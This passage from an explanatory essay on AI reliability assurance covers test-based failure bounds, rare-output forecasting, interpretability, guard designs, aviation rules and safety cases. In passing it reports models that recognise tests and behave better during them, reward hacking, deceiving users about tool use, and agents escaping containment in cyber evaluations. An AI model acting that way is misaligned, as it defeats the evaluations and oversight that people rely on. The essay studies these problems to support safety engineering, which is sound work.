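Retesting is feasible for a very large service. It answers about 60 billion prompts in two months, so testing each new version on three billion would add 5% to its computing. A hospital that builds a small service on the same model and changes the service's instructions every week can't run comparable tests.

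Rates of misbehaviour can also change without a new release. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates of various kinds of misbehaviour and found that they often varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next. Updates to the instructions that OpenAI gives its models may explain some of this, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of users. Still, a tester has weak grounds for assuming that one week's sample describes the next week.

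### Models that recognise a test

Ordinary software behaves better during tests only if a programmer has made it do so, as Volkswagen's engineers did with diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution during them. A language model may learn to recognise tests and behave better during them without anyone intending it, because test prompts often differ noticeably from real use. They may describe an implausibly neat moral dilemma, or make a harmful request in a way no real user would.

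Suppose a model identifies 99% of the prompts in a test as tests and behaves well on all of those. Of 10,000 clean results, only 100 are then evidence of how it behaves in real use, and they support an upper limit of 3% on its failure rate instead of 0.03%. If it identifies every prompt as a test, the results support no limit. The tester does not know what share of the prompts the model identifies, and running more of the same prompts will not reveal it.

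Williams and colleagues measured how often OpenAI's models suspected they were being evaluated. The models did so far more often on traditional evaluations than in real traffic, but about as often on the replayed conversations as in real traffic. This is good evidence that the problem is real and that realistic prompts reduce it. However, the measurement must rely on some sign of suspicion, so it could miss a model that recognised tests without showing it.

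Replaying ordinary conversations also has a drawback, because they include few of the rare and dangerous situations that testers care about most, such as a chance for the model to disable its own monitoring. Testers have to invent those situations, which brings back the risk that they look invented. Agents that use tools are harder to test, because the test must also imitate files, websites and other programs convincingly.

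In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) consider the worst case, a model that looks for clues about whether it is in training and behaves well only during training. They suggest constructing a distribution of inputs so broad that anything the model could meet in use has at least a tiny probability, and then estimating the chance of a catastrophic output over that distribution. Such outputs might be far too rare to appear in any sample, so the idea depends on estimating failure rates without observing a single failure.

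### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

When a test finds no failures, the failure count doesn't show that some prompts may have come much closer to failure than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences by measuring each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a given harmful behaviour. Testers can calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each word of a particular harmful reply, or estimate it by running the prompt many times.

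The method, which Jones and colleagues developed mostly at Anthropic, starts by converting each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Let S be the share of prompts that score above ψ. For many distributions, the highest scores roughly follow a straight line,

ln S = aψ + b,

where a is negative. The testers fit this line to the ten highest scores in their test. They then set S to 1/n to find the score that one prompt in n should exceed, which is −(ln n + b)/a.

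If p is written as a power of ten, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent by the same proportion, for example by half.

| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability expected | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^-8 | Test |
| 1,000 | 10^-4 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10% | Forecast |
| 1 million | 32% | Forecast |
| 1 billion | 87% | Forecast |

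A tester who ran each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no failure, yet the trend suggests that one prompt among the first million will cause a failure about a third of the time it is run. The forecast is sensitive to the slope. If the exponent shrank by a quarter each time instead of a half, that prompt would cause a failure 2% of the time.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecasts with the true values. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

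The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these misses would make no practical difference, since the probabilities of one exact harmful sentence were mostly tiny. A smaller, more realistic trial counted any reply containing a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether some prompt would succeed more than half the time.

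None of these trials reached the scale that motivates the method. Jones and colleagues say their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, and that finding the true values for millions or billions of prompts would cost too much. They expect the line to extend that far, but the forecast is needed where nobody can check it, which is also Butler and Finelli's objection to reliability growth models. Jones and colleagues also assume that deployment brings more prompts of the same kind, and do not account for changes in what people ask.

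Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the method can fail at far fewer than a billion prompts. They used real prompts marked as toxic in a public collection to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one case, which they picked to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was about 60 times too low.

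They trace such errors partly to the shape of the tail, which may not be a straight line, and partly to rare kinds of prompt. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 has an odd format that always makes the model fail. A test of 1,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including one, and if it doesn't, the line describes only the ordinary prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if behaviour on common inputs carries little information about behaviour on rare ones, no forecasting method can overcome this limit.

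Their remedy is to train the model to make the forecasts more accurate. During training they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, and adjust the model to reduce the error in forecasting the second from the first. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error about sixtyfold on new prompts. It also lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training directly against failures did. The method is promising for known weaknesses, but the rare prompts have to appear in the training set, so a weakness that nobody has included would probably remain as unpredictable as before.

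### Looking inside the model

Wu and Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center, tried to estimate the probability of a rare output directly. They fed strings of randomly chosen words or characters to very small language models, of one, two and four layers, and estimated how often a given word would be the model's first choice to come next. They picked words for which this probability was between 10^-9 and 10^-5, and found the true values by running each model about 4.3 billion times. They limited the methods under test to 65,536 runs.

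One approach was importance sampling. The shop's till, for example, fails on baskets of more than 99 items, which make up about one basket in 100,000. A tester who suspects large baskets makes half of her test baskets that large, and in 100 tests the till fails about 50 times. Such baskets are 50,000 times as common in her tests as in use, so she counts each failure as 1/50,000 of a failure. This gives 0.001 failures in 100 tests, or the correct rate of one in 100,000. If she had suspected refunds instead, she would probably have seen no failures and estimated a rate of zero.

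The other approach does not need to find a failing input. Wu and Hilton recorded the numbers inside the model just before it chose a word, split each record into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion combinations. Similarly, a shopkeeper could combine every price with every quantity from 100 purchases to get 10,000 imaginary ones. The method is valid only if the two parts are independent. Price and quantity usually are not, because customers tend to buy fewer of an item when it is expensive.

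Importance sampling gave the better estimates, but Wu and Hilton still thought the second approach worth pursuing because some failures may be nearly impossible to find by searching. For example, if a program scrambles its input thoroughly, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but it is easy to calculate how often that output should occur.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on the same models and objected to how Wu and Hilton had scored it. Wu and Hilton had first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a company testing a real model would not know. Without that adjustment, importance sampling often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest words, and the method that combines internal records tended to give estimates that were too high.

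Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into steps, so that a chance of one in a million becomes six successive chances of one in ten. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered, and some were far too low. The best method therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In a safety decision, an estimate that is too high wastes effort, whereas an estimate of zero may lead somebody to release the model.

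Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to larger models and complete replies. They altered a model's internal state so that it gave harmful answers more readily, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to have written it. For a given request, they could estimate a probability of about 10^-4 from 500 replies, and their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 replies by the original model. They could check this because events with a probability of 10^-4 are common enough to count. Wu and Hilton could check estimates down to 10^-9 only because their models were small enough to run billions of times.

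### Harms that testing can measure

Many failures of language models are frequent enough to measure without extrapolation. Williams and colleagues used their replayed conversations to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways, such as deceiving a user about its use of tools. They fixed the predictions before looking at the real rates. Across this and similar analyses of two earlier models, most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half from one model to the next, the predicted direction of change was correct 84% of the time.

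The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn credit in training without doing what its developers wanted. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated conditions and the real service, which better engineering might remove. They estimate that without them, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Assuming that nothing would change from the previous model was about as accurate overall, but that method can't predict a new problem.

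The method can also detect only fairly common failures. Williams and colleagues set the threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000, or 30,000 cases a day at a billion prompts a day. The 1.3 million conversations they analysed had only a 12% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations.

Whether that is good enough depends on the harm. Zhao gives a made-up example of a customer-support service in which serious failures, such as wrong billing advice, must occur in fewer than 2.5% of conversations. Testers estimate a rate of 1.8%, but the upper limit at 95% confidence is 2.9%, so they reject the claim that the service meets the requirement. About 1,400 conversations with the same failure rate would bring the upper limit down to 2.5%. Staff could read that many, and the company could repeat the test after every change. Pan and colleagues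 mention an airline whose chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. An airline can estimate how often that happens and compensate the people it affects.

Instructions for making a biological weapon are a different matter, because one success could be too many and the people asking will choose their prompts carefully. At a billion prompts a day, a limit of 10^-9 per prompt would still allow about one success a day. Nobody can vouch that an assumed operational profile matches the prompts determined attackers will use.

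Monitoring a model after release can find failures that earlier tests missed, as it has with robotaxis. At a billion prompts a day, a one-in-a-million failure occurs about 1,000 times on the first day, but the company will notice only if its graders recognise it. Jones and colleagues also suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during use, which could show that a model is close to a failure before anyone receives a harmful reply.

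## Whether design and process evidence exists for AI systems

Aviation regulators approve flight software without a measured failure rate because engineers can read the program, link each part of it to a requirement and explain why it works. A trained model, such as the network that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images, provides much less of this evidence. Its developers choose examples and a training method, and a computer then adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are mostly right.

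Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that people should trust a critical component only if they understand almost completely what it does and why. Bloomfield and Rushby think such understanding is infeasible for trained components, so they recommend trusting simpler, conventionally engineered components that guard the trained ones. They last revised the report in June 2025 and have defended the position in shorter papers.

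### What a trained model offers in place of a design

Flight software starts from a specification, such as the rule for when an airliner's spoilers may rise. Nobody can write such a rule for recognising a pedestrian from pixel brightness, so developers train systems on examples instead. These examples replace the specification, but they cover only the cases that somebody collected. There are so many that developers often use another AI system to label them, and Bloomfield and Rushby do not regard such labels as high quality.

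The nearest thing a language model has to a specification is a list of principles. Anthropic has used one such list to train its Claude models to prefer the less harmful of two replies while avoiding replies that are too "preachy". Two careful testers could disagree about whether a given reply follows these principles.

DO-178C also requires developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it. In a trained network, one weight may affect many behaviours, and nobody can point to the weights that implement a particular requirement. Developers can trace requirements to the training data, but that proves less. Suppose a bank removes race from the data because its loan model must not use race. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the model may use a substitute, such as the applicant's postcode.

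Tracing from the product back to its requirements is even harder. The Overarching Properties, a possible basis for future aircraft certification in the United States, include "innocuity", which means that anything the requirements did not call for must have no unacceptable effect. In ordinary software, this extra content might be the unused part of a mathematical library. If a company builds a medical adviser on a general language model, nearly everything the model can do is extra, possibly including giving instructions for chemical weapons.

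Reviewers can read the program that runs a network, but it consists mostly of multiplications and additions and looks much the same whatever the network has learned. Meeting coverage rules is also weak evidence. In many networks, the only decision in the arithmetic is whether a number is above zero. A single input usually produces both outcomes many times, so one test can achieve full MC/DC of that code.

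The remaining evidence is the process and its track record. Airliners have flown roughly a billion hours with software approved under much the same rules. Developers of language models, however, change their methods with each generation, and even ten known successes would justify only about 92% confidence that the next model would succeed too.

In their 2024 conference paper, Bloomfield and Rushby divide conventional assurance into eight steps. For trained components in general, the difficult steps are specifying how the system works and verifying that it meets its safety requirements. A general-purpose model also makes the five earlier steps harder, including analysing hazards and checking that the safety requirements deal with all of them. Its developer does not know where people will use it, so whoever builds an application on the model has to do that work. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute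 the failures of modern aircraft to errors in checking the safety requirements, one of the steps that a general-purpose model makes harder.

### Proofs about neural networks

A proof might make up for unreadable weights, because it can cover every input even if nobody understands why the network works. The best-known attempt at such a proof concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its engineers had calculated a table that scored each possible manoeuvre in each situation, but it took up more than two gigabytes, so they trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in a few megabytes. Each network takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

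These networks have 300 simple units each. A unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. A much smaller network shows how a proof can work. It reads the distance d to an obstacle, in metres, and the car brakes whenever the network's score is positive. One unit outputs max(0, 14 − d), another outputs max(0, d − 8), and the score is the first output minus the second.

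The engineer wants to prove that the car brakes at every distance up to 10 metres. Up to 8 metres, the second unit outputs zero and the score is 14 − d, which is at least 6. From 8 to 10 metres, both units are active and the score is 22 − 2d, which is at least 2. The score is therefore positive throughout the range, so the engineer needs only two cases to prove the claim for infinitely many distances.

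With 300 units there are 2^300 possible combinations of active and inactive units, or about 10^90. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a method that splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary for the proof. They proved, for example, that 42 of the ACAS Xu networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead, within a certain range and approaching. They also found a situation in which one network broke a rule. Some of their checks ran out of time.

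ACAS Xu was an unusually favourable case. The networks were small, their inputs were physical quantities, and the table served as a specification. For a camera image, an engineer cannot state the condition "if there is a pedestrian" as a formula about pixels. Researchers therefore usually prove robustness, meaning that small changes to an image do not change the network's output. Robustness does not ensure accuracy, since a network that labelled every image "empty road" would be perfectly robust. Bloomfield and Rushby object that robustness is the wrong property, because what matters is whether the car perceives the road accurately.

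They also report that guarantees of robustness had not reached systems as complex as a self-driving car's object detector. The methods are becoming able to handle larger networks, so this limit may move. The lack of a specification is harder to overcome. Faster computers would not help prove that a language model never writes harmful text, because nobody has formally defined harmful text.

Some researchers hope to remove this obstacle as well with "Guaranteed Safe AI", which combines a formal safety specification, a mathematical model of the world and a verifier that checks the AI system against both. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that this covers only three of their eight steps and leaves out hazard analysis and the check on the requirements, though they acknowledge that the missing steps may be implicit. The guarantee would still depend on the model of the world being accurate, just as the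 proof about the shop's till depended on its scanner reporting each item once.

### Interpretability as evidence about a design

Another way to recover design evidence is interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network's internal numbers represent. Researchers record the activity inside a model as it reads a large amount of text, look for recurring patterns, and check which texts produce each one. They can then strengthen or suppress a pattern and see how the model's replies change. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge progress in linking groups of units to concepts, but think the field is still some way from the understanding that assurance requires.

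The evidence for AI systems falls short largely because it is incomplete. A person who has read all of the spoiler code can say that nothing else in it raises the spoilers. Suppose researchers find the pattern that makes a model refuse to explain how to build a bomb, and confirm that the model answers when they suppress that pattern. They have learned how one refusal works, but not whether a request written as a story would bypass it. Dijkstra pointed out that passing tests does not prove a program has no bugs. Similarly, failing to find a dangerous mechanism does not prove that there is none unless the search covered the whole network.

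Partial understanding of a system could still help a lot, because an assessor who starts out more confident in it needs less testing to reach the same conclusion. Interpretability might provide some of that initial confidence if researchers knew how often their methods find real flaws. They could estimate this by planting flaws in a model and counting how many a colleague finds, although planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

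Language models can also write out their reasoning, but reviewing this text is not equivalent to reviewing code, because even a sound written argument does not show that the model arrived at its answer that way. Pan and colleagues warn that a model may compose a fluent explanation after the fact. They also warn that a correct answer can follow an invalid argument, and they count such an answer as a failure of reasoning. This rule is sensible when the next answer may depend on the same bad argument.

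### Guards that engineers can check

If engineers cannot rule out faults in a trained component, they can try to stop those faults from causing harm. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. A trained network flies the aircraft while a conventional navigation system tracks its position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the aircraft is about to leave that airspace. F3269-17, an industry guideline for unmanned aircraft, endorses this kind of arrangement.

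The arithmetic is the same as for Littlewood and Rushby's pair of programs, one complex and one possibly perfect. Suppose the network heads out of the permitted airspace on one flight in 100, and an assessor is 99.9% confident that the guard has no relevant fault. Leaving aside causes that could disable both, the aircraft escapes on at most one flight in 100,000. To show the same limit without a guard, the operator would need 300,000 flights without an escape. The assessor needs to know only how often the network misbehaves, which is easy to measure at one flight in 100.

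The guard works only if it can sense the danger without using a trained network itself. A self-driving car's guard, for example, has to know where other road users are. Radar and emergency braking can deal with some hazards, but there are many kinds of crash. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted 5.9 million crashes involving human drivers into 37 types, and tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic braking helped somewhat with rear-end collisions and not at all with sideways collisions at intersections.

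A guard that relies on the car's trained perception would share its mistakes. In 2018, the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. She was walking a bicycle, and the software kept changing her label between "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" and "unknown", so it never correctly predicted her path. A guard that checked the car's planned movements against the same perception output would probably have approved them.

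Bloomfield and Rushby therefore favour three layers for a car. A trained system does the driving, a separately built one watches for danger with its own perception, and a simple conventional backup brakes in an emergency. If the driving system identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, the backup, which cannot tell a box from a rock, would brake hard at the last moment. The second system cannot identify the object either, but it detects it early enough to change lanes. This system needs only modest assurance, because its job is to keep the backup from braking so often that passengers find the car intolerable.

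Designers can also change the system's task to suit the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own track instead of having it share the road, so that it doesn't need sophisticated perception. This is sound advice, but a robotaxi company can't follow it because its business depends on driving on shared roads.

### Whether a guard can recognise harmful text

The case for guards is weaker for language models, because whether a text is harmful often depends on context outside the text. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a request to rewrite an essay, which may come from someone writing in a second language or from a student hiding plagiarism. The two requests can be worded identically, so a guard that checks only the text cannot distinguish them.

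A guard simple enough to verify would be something like a list of forbidden words. It would block a history question about the bombing of Coventry and pass a request for explosives that avoided the listed words. In a later paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) accept that systems built around language models need external checks and that the checks will probably use more AI. Such checks would lack the verifiable simplicity that made the aircraft's guard trustworthy.

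Some tasks avoid this difficulty because conventional software can check the result. A program can confirm that every train in a travel plan exists and that the connections are long enough. A bank can rerun a loan application with the applicant's race or gender changed and compare the answers. Neither check requires trust in the model, but most conversations cannot be checked this way.

Trained guards can still remove many failures. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers reported that language-model filters had cut the success rate of attacks in an automated test from 86% to 4.4%. This is a large gain, but a guard that misses 4.4% of attacks is known to be imperfect. Its probability of imperfection in Littlewood and Rushby's formula is therefore 1, and including the guard does not improve the formula's result.

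False alarms are another problem. Suppose a guard screens a billion prompts a day, of which 10,000 are dangerous, and it flags 95% of the dangerous ones and 0.4% of the rest. It would flag 9,500 dangerous prompts and about 4 million harmless ones each day. Staff could hardly read them all, so the company must either refuse millions of reasonable requests or set the guard to flag fewer prompts.

In one respect, a language model is easier to safeguard than an aircraft, because it can usually decline to answer, as a reactor can shut down. A wrong refusal normally wastes some of the user's time, but it could be dangerous if the user is asking how to help a poisoned child.

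A conventional guard is better suited to AI agents that use tools, because it can examine their actions instead of their words. Pan and colleagues suggest instructing an agent as carefully as one would a junior operator, but giving it no more authority than an untrusted computer account. An independent gate, which the agent cannot alter, then checks each action against a list of permitted tools and targets.

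Such a gate can stop an action such as deleting a customer database, but may miss a harmful sequence of individually ordinary steps. It also has to be in place and switched on. Pan and colleagues cite cyber evaluations in which agents escaped containment or used open network paths to affect real systems while the usual safeguards were weakened or disabled.

### Whether the guard and the model fail together

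If the model and its guard are both trained, the chance of harm is

P(model fails) × P(guard misses the failure, given that the model has failed).

The second factor is easy to get wrong. Suppose the model gives a harmful reply to one prompt in 10,000, and the guard misses 1% of the harmful texts in its own tests. Multiplying the two rates gives one harmful reply getting past the guard per million prompts. But if the guard misses 30% of the model's harmful replies, because the prompts that fool the model are also hard for the guard, the true rate is thirty times higher.

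Engineers can measure the second factor, the guard's miss rate, directly, but this gives no tighter limit than testing the model and guard together. A million prompts produce about 100 harmful replies. If the guard catches all 100, its miss rate on such replies is below 3% at 95% confidence, so the combined rate is below 3 in a million. The failure-free formula gives the same limit if the whole system produces no harmful output in a million prompts. Engineers can also measure the guard's miss rate on harmful replies from other sources, but those may not resemble the ones this model gives.

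Like Butler and Finelli, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that nobody can validate independence at high reliability, though they think modest confidence in it is feasible. They are most sceptical of guardrails inside the model, since these rely on the model's own representation of the situation. An external guard built by other people is better, but it and the model may have been trained on much the same text. Separately written programs raise the same problem, but those at least have different authors.

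They also doubt that serious failures will decline much as models improve, and borrow an example from Phil Koopman to explain why. In the example, one system has 100 faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100 million demands. Another has 100,000 faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100 billion demands. Both systems fail about once in a million demands. After a billion demands, engineers will have seen almost every fault in the first system but only about 1% of those in the second. Fixing the faults they have seen makes the first system nearly perfect but leaves the second almost unchanged.

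Nobody knows which of these systems a language model resembles. The variety of things people ask suggests that it is more like the second, although one round of training may remove many related faults at once, which a programmer's fix rarely does. The example is therefore a good reason not to assume steady improvement, but it does not rule out improvement.

Bloomfield and Rushby's claim that language models have no understanding of the world is more open to dispute, and they allow that some implicit understanding may emerge from training. Their argument for guards does not need this claim, because even if a model understood the world very well, engineers could still have no way to check in advance what it will do.

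### Confidence in place of correctness

Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, questions whether critical-systems engineering sets the right standard for most software. Shaw proposes that engineers decide, for each project, how confident they need to be that the software is fit for its purpose, rather than aim for correctness in general. The required confidence rises with the harm a failure could do and the chance that nobody will notice the problem in time.

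She replaces the specification with a "credential", a list of statements that each give a property, its value, how credible the value is and where it came from. The customer-service assistant from the last section might have this one.

| Property | Value | Credibility | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong billing advice | below 2.5% of conversations | 95% confidence | requirement |
| Wrong billing advice | 1.8%, and at most 2.9% | 95% confidence | test on sampled conversations |
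| Wrong billing advice | worse after price changes | medium | staff judgement |

The table shows that the evidence does not yet meet the requirement and that staff suspect a problem the test may have missed. A conventional specification has nowhere to record the information in the second and third rows.

Shaw also explains why even a careful specification can be misunderstood. In an example from the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson, a chemical plant's computer was supposed to leave all controlled variables unchanged if a fault occurred. The engineers meant quantities such as temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought they meant the valve settings. When a fault occurred just after the computer had opened a valve to add catalyst, the valve stayed open and the reactor overheated. Shaw thinks language models make such mistakes more likely because much of what people mean is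 missing from the records companies train the models on.

Shaw also says that the statistical basis of language models cannot support the hard assurances that safety engineering needs. This seems too strong if it means that probabilities are the obstacle, because reactor protection systems have probabilistic requirements too. The difficulty is supporting a claim that the probability of failure is very small. Shaw's method would show that difficulty, with a demanding requirement in one row and weak evidence in the next, but would not solve it. She says that a catalogue of assurance techniques, from which engineers could choose the cheapest adequate combination, is an open problem.

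Pan and colleagues are more confident that existing methods are enough. They say that a reliability engineer can start without a new statistical method by writing a "reliability case", which states the system's purpose, the conditions covered, what counts as a failure, what tests and monitoring have found, and which changes invalidate that evidence.

Pan and colleagues demonstrate this with 479 disengagements by four companies' self-driving test cars in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's disengagement rate per mile fell by about 2% a month, but its monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent. After allowing for this, they could not distinguish the trend from no change. Assuming independence would have made it look like weak evidence of improvement. Cruise's rate fell by 7% a month and Pony AI's by 14%, and both declines remained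 distinguishable from no change after the correction.

The calculation was possible only because California made companies report their mileage. Pan and colleagues find no comparable records for AI agents. Registries describe incidents but do not record how many tasks agents completed without one, so nobody can calculate an incident rate. For now, Pan and colleagues describe the controls they recommend for agents as good engineering practice, and say nobody has measured how these controls affect failures in real use.

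### Draft aviation rules for learned components

The European aviation regulator, EASA, is trying to extend the approach behind DO-178C to trained components. Its March 2024 guidance sets out "learning assurance", which applies development assurance to the process of learning from data. Applicants define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that the data represent those conditions, document the training, and then verify both the trained model and the version that runs on the aircraft's computer.

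The guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. It requires that the model stop learning before approval. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on a formal proposal along these lines. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, have been drafting a joint process standard for machine learning.

Under EASA's guidance, but not under DO-178C, applicants should give a bound on how much worse the model might perform on new data than on the data already seen. Under one standard bound, the true error rate exceeds the rate measured on n fresh test cases by more than ε with a probability of at most e^(−2nε²). To be 95% confident that the excess is no more than 10^-4, the applicant needs about 150 million test cases, and for 10^-9, about 1.5 × 10^18.

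Other bounds are tighter, and the failure-free formula needs only 30,000 cases for a limit of 10^-4 if the model makes no errors on them. But all of these bounds assume that the test cases come from the conditions of real use, and none makes 10^-9 practical to demonstrate. If an error in a trained component could be catastrophic, the aircraft will therefore need something else to prevent the catastrophe. In practice, the draft rules lead towards the guarded designs that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

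### Developers' safety cases

Companies that build the most capable language models have begun to adopt safety cases. Google DeepMind's safety framework, revised in September 2025, calls for a safety case review before the release of a model that has reached certain dangerous capability levels. In such a case, the developer can argue that the model is unable to do serious harm, that safeguards would prevent such harm, or that the model would not try to cause it. The evidence usually combines capability tests, attempts by specialists to defeat the safeguards, and monitoring.

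An argument from inability resembles a claim of perfection, because if a model cannot help anyone design a pathogen, it does not matter how often people ask. But the argument must be made again for each new model, which may be able to do what the last one could not. It also depends on testers having tried hard enough to bring out what the model can do.

Bloomfield and Rushby examined company and government frameworks in 2024 and found only weak forms of assurance, such as having test teams attack the model and then adjusting the model itself to fix the problems. They compared this to a fox guarding the henhouse. Developers, including Anthropic, have since added separate filters, so the criticism applies less now. Bloomfield and Rushby's own standard for a safety case is much stricter. No credible new information must be able to change its conclusion, reviewers should try to break it, and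 its writers must record any remaining doubt and show that it is negligible. No current argument about a language model's behaviour in open-ended use is likely to meet this standard.

A safety case need not include a failure rate, and developers' frameworks have mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, not limits on how often it may cause harm. Bloomfield and Rushby offer a rough scale, which they call speculative, in which weak assurance corresponds to a failure rate of about 10^-3, modest to 10^-6 and strong to 10^-9. They suggest 10^-12 for threats to humanity's existence. If that rate applied to each prompt, demonstrating it would take about eight years of failure-free testing at a billion prompts a day.

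In September 2026 OpenAI supported requiring safety cases for frontier training, the training of the most capable models. A company would need such a case before the finished model existed, so it could not rely on tests of that model. Much of the argument would have to be about containment, including which networks the model's agents can reach during training, what credentials they hold and who can stop the run. Engineers can specify and review these things with conventional methods, so a guard of the kind Bloomfield and Rushby describe is more practical for containment than for judging what a model writes.
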